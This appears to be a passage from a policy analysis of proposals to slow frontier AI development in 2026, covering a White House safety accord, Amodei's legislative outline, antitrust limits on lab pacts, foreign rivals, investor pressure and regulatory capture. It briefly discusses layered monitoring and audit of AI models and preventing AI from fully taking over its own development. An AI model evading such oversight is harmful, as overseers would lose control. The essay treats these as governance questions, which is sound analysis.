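On September 29, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly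 to set standards.

The accord sets no limit on speed and creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord could still make a later slowdown easier. A lab that already has auditors and a board committee could use them to show that it is keeping to a limit. But Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Rivals will learn little from audits that each company designs for itself.

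In November, Amodei outlined federal legislation with five parts. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, allow tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and would slow frontier labs more generally. Under the outline, the government could block risky training, and labs would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken toward these principles.

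A waiting period is easier to check than a limit on progress. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up vary widely with the method, so a lab accused of breaking a limit could usually find a method that put it within the limit. A wait only requires agreement on dates and on which models count as much stronger. If a lab now completes a new generation every six months, and the wait adds two or three months to each cycle, its pace falls by a quarter to a third. The effect would be smaller if the lab could use its older models during the wait to prepare the next training run.

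| Attempt | Who must comply | Limit on speed | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody | None, but it requests tools for setting one | Nobody | None |
| Amodei's first step, September | Anthropic | None | Embedded evaluators | Loss of reputation |
| White House accord, September | Six companies, voluntarily | None | The company, its board and an outside auditor | Loss of reputation |
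| Amodei's outline, November | Frontier labs, if Congress passes it | A wait before stronger models help build their successors, and government power to block training | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Depends on the law |

*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) proposes measures that one lab could adopt without waiting for the others. A named person would be responsible for each important decision, a supervisor would have the authority to stop work, and the lab would publish two "clocks", the time it takes to build a model and the time it takes to check it. McKee examined fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost every one began with a single rule that one party adopted first.

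Published clocks would give rivals some of the information that the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to trust each other, though they would not slow anyone down by themselves. If checking took longer every year while building took less time, outsiders could also see that a lab was moving away from the safety line.

### Whether a pact would be legal

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Its lawyers might advise against signing an agreement to do so, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause might be treated as one of these because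 the labs would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on the way a pause is arranged. Under the proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it and tells the other labs, which pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. If the labs sign a contract, a court might condemn it automatically. A middle version, in which each lab contracts separately with a shared auditor, is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still restrict the others' output.

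Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties make a pact effective by giving the labs confidence in one another. They also make it legally dangerous, because they prove that an agreement exists.

Courts may not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient if the risks were catastrophic and fell on people who aren't customers. But a lab would still face years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy. A friendly White House could not protect it from all of these.

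The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model avoid this problem because they never sign an agreement. Each sees the other's speed and decides for itself, which is much closer to the version Felstead considers low-risk. Real labs could try the same thing by publishing their progress and slowing down separately. But a lab that publicly promises to slow down if its rivals do is beginning to make them an offer, and a court might treat the promise as one.

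The cleanest solution is a law requiring labs to stop or slow down under specified conditions, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. In June, Felstead saw no sign of one coming soon. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue guidelines explaining when safety agreements are acceptable, though private parties could still sue. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

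Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a binding pact between labs. However, it allows any lab to slow down alone, so it does not explain why labs move as fast as they do now.

### Rivals outside the agreement

Even a lawful pact among American labs would leave out the developers closest behind them. If the American labs halved their pace while a follower kept to their old one, the gap would close at half the old pace, so the follower would catch up in twice the time it is now behind. The best open-weight models trail by about four months on a broad index, so they would catch up in about eight. At cyber tasks they trail by six to seven months and would catch up in 12 to 14. If the nearest rival country is a year behind, as the AI Futures Project estimates, it would catch up in two years.

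These figures are probably too low, since followers copy from leaders and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. Chinese developers also have fewer chips. Even so, the range overlaps with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, so a domestic slowdown could be useful without China's participation. Once the followers caught up, the slowdown would have to end or they would have to join it.

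Amodei proposes combining talks with China and tight export controls. He welcomes a White House agreement with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also replies to the objection about China by saying that the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. In his essay, Amodei asks Congress for three bills to that end, which Mowshowitz supports.

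The two parts of this policy conflict somewhat, because China has less reason to accept a joint limit while the US is trying to widen its lead. But China also has more to gain from a deal if the controls work. A deal between the two countries would need much better checks than a domestic one, because neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors work inside its leading labs.

Open-weight models are harder to include in a slowdown, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using and modifying it. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, while saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Blocking distillation would slow trailing labs without restricting what they publish, but it would not stop those that make their own discoveries.

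Some campaigners want to start with an international agreement to slow down AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands one. Such an agreement would cover more of the important rivals than a domestic rule, but it would probably take much longer to negotiate.

### Investors who expect growth

Investors may object to a slowdown even if every lab takes part. In the constant-hazard example, profits at firms that slow down grow at 0.15 a year instead of 0.3, so after five years they are 2.1 times their starting level rather than 4.5 times. Shareholders might accept slower growth in exchange for a lower risk of losing everything, but a company with large fixed payments might not survive it. Anthropic has signed very large spending commitments on the assumption of fast growth.

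Impatience makes firms less willing to slow down. If the hazard rises as AI gets further above the safety line, most of the danger from racing comes later, and investors who heavily discount the future give it little weight. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in this case, firms with higher discount rates will pace themselves only if the technology is more dangerous.

Both companies were under financial pressure around the time of the accord. Basu reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was trying to raise money from private investors at the same time. A private company answers to fewer shareholders, but they also expect growth.

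Investors would more easily accept a rule that applied to all the labs than restraint by one lab. Customers could not leave for a faster rival, revenue would keep growing for a while as more people adopted existing models, and the labs could spend less on the next model. The rule would also protect executives from the complaint that they chose to give up a lead. The investors with the most to lose would be those who financed data centers for models that labs could no longer build on schedule.

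### The charge of regulatory capture

A rule that is good for the leading labs' investors might be bad for everyone else. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Sacks had praised the White House accord, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings from two people who agree on little else, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and Cory Doctorow, a writer and longtime critic of large technology companies.

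The charge is strongest if it allows that Amodei is sincere. People who run a leading lab naturally propose rules their own company can meet, and Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has evaluators in its offices. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, but at least a quarter of what MiniMax or Z.ai recently spent on R&D compute in a year. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation would also hurt followers more than leaders.

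A joint slowdown could be profitable for the labs even if AI posed no danger. They spend billions on research for leads that last a few months. If they all agreed to spend less, each could keep its customers and save the money, as in a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh's model can't be used to test this possibility, because development costs nothing in it and no new firms can enter. The firms in the model therefore slow down only because of danger. Real labs have other reasons to slow down, such as saving money, so their support for pacing is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

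Amodei writes that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before. The details of the November plan are a better defense against that charge than the company's record. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that federal law should mainly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from liability. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would normally prefer a single national rule and immunity for following it.

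A limit on the most advanced models would restrict the leaders first. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower catches up, which is the opposite of what an incumbent wants. Lawmakers could help smaller developers further by applying the rules only above a certain level of capability or compute.

That exemption would soon end under a fixed threshold, because followers reach the leaders' current abilities within months. A threshold that kept rising to spare them would let them release models as dangerous as the ones that first prompted the rules. Felstead wants a narrow exception to antitrust law for safety agreements, with conditions to stop labs from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. The same approach could work here if someone other than the leading labs set the thresholds and chose the evaluators.

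The critics have interests too. Horowitz's firm invests in AI start-ups, and the accord that Sacks praised lets the largest companies meet regularly and write their own standards, an arrangement at least as open to capture as a law. A company's motive for supporting a rule also doesn't determine whether the rule is good. Large drug companies benefit when expensive trials keep small competitors out, but few people would abolish the trials.

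A lab's support for a rule is more informative when the rule would burden that lab more than its rivals. Requiring a license to train any large model would mostly burden newcomers, while the lab with the strongest model would be most affected by a required wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. If Anthropic still supports the wait when it is clearly ahead, it will be harder to accuse it of seeking regulatory capture.
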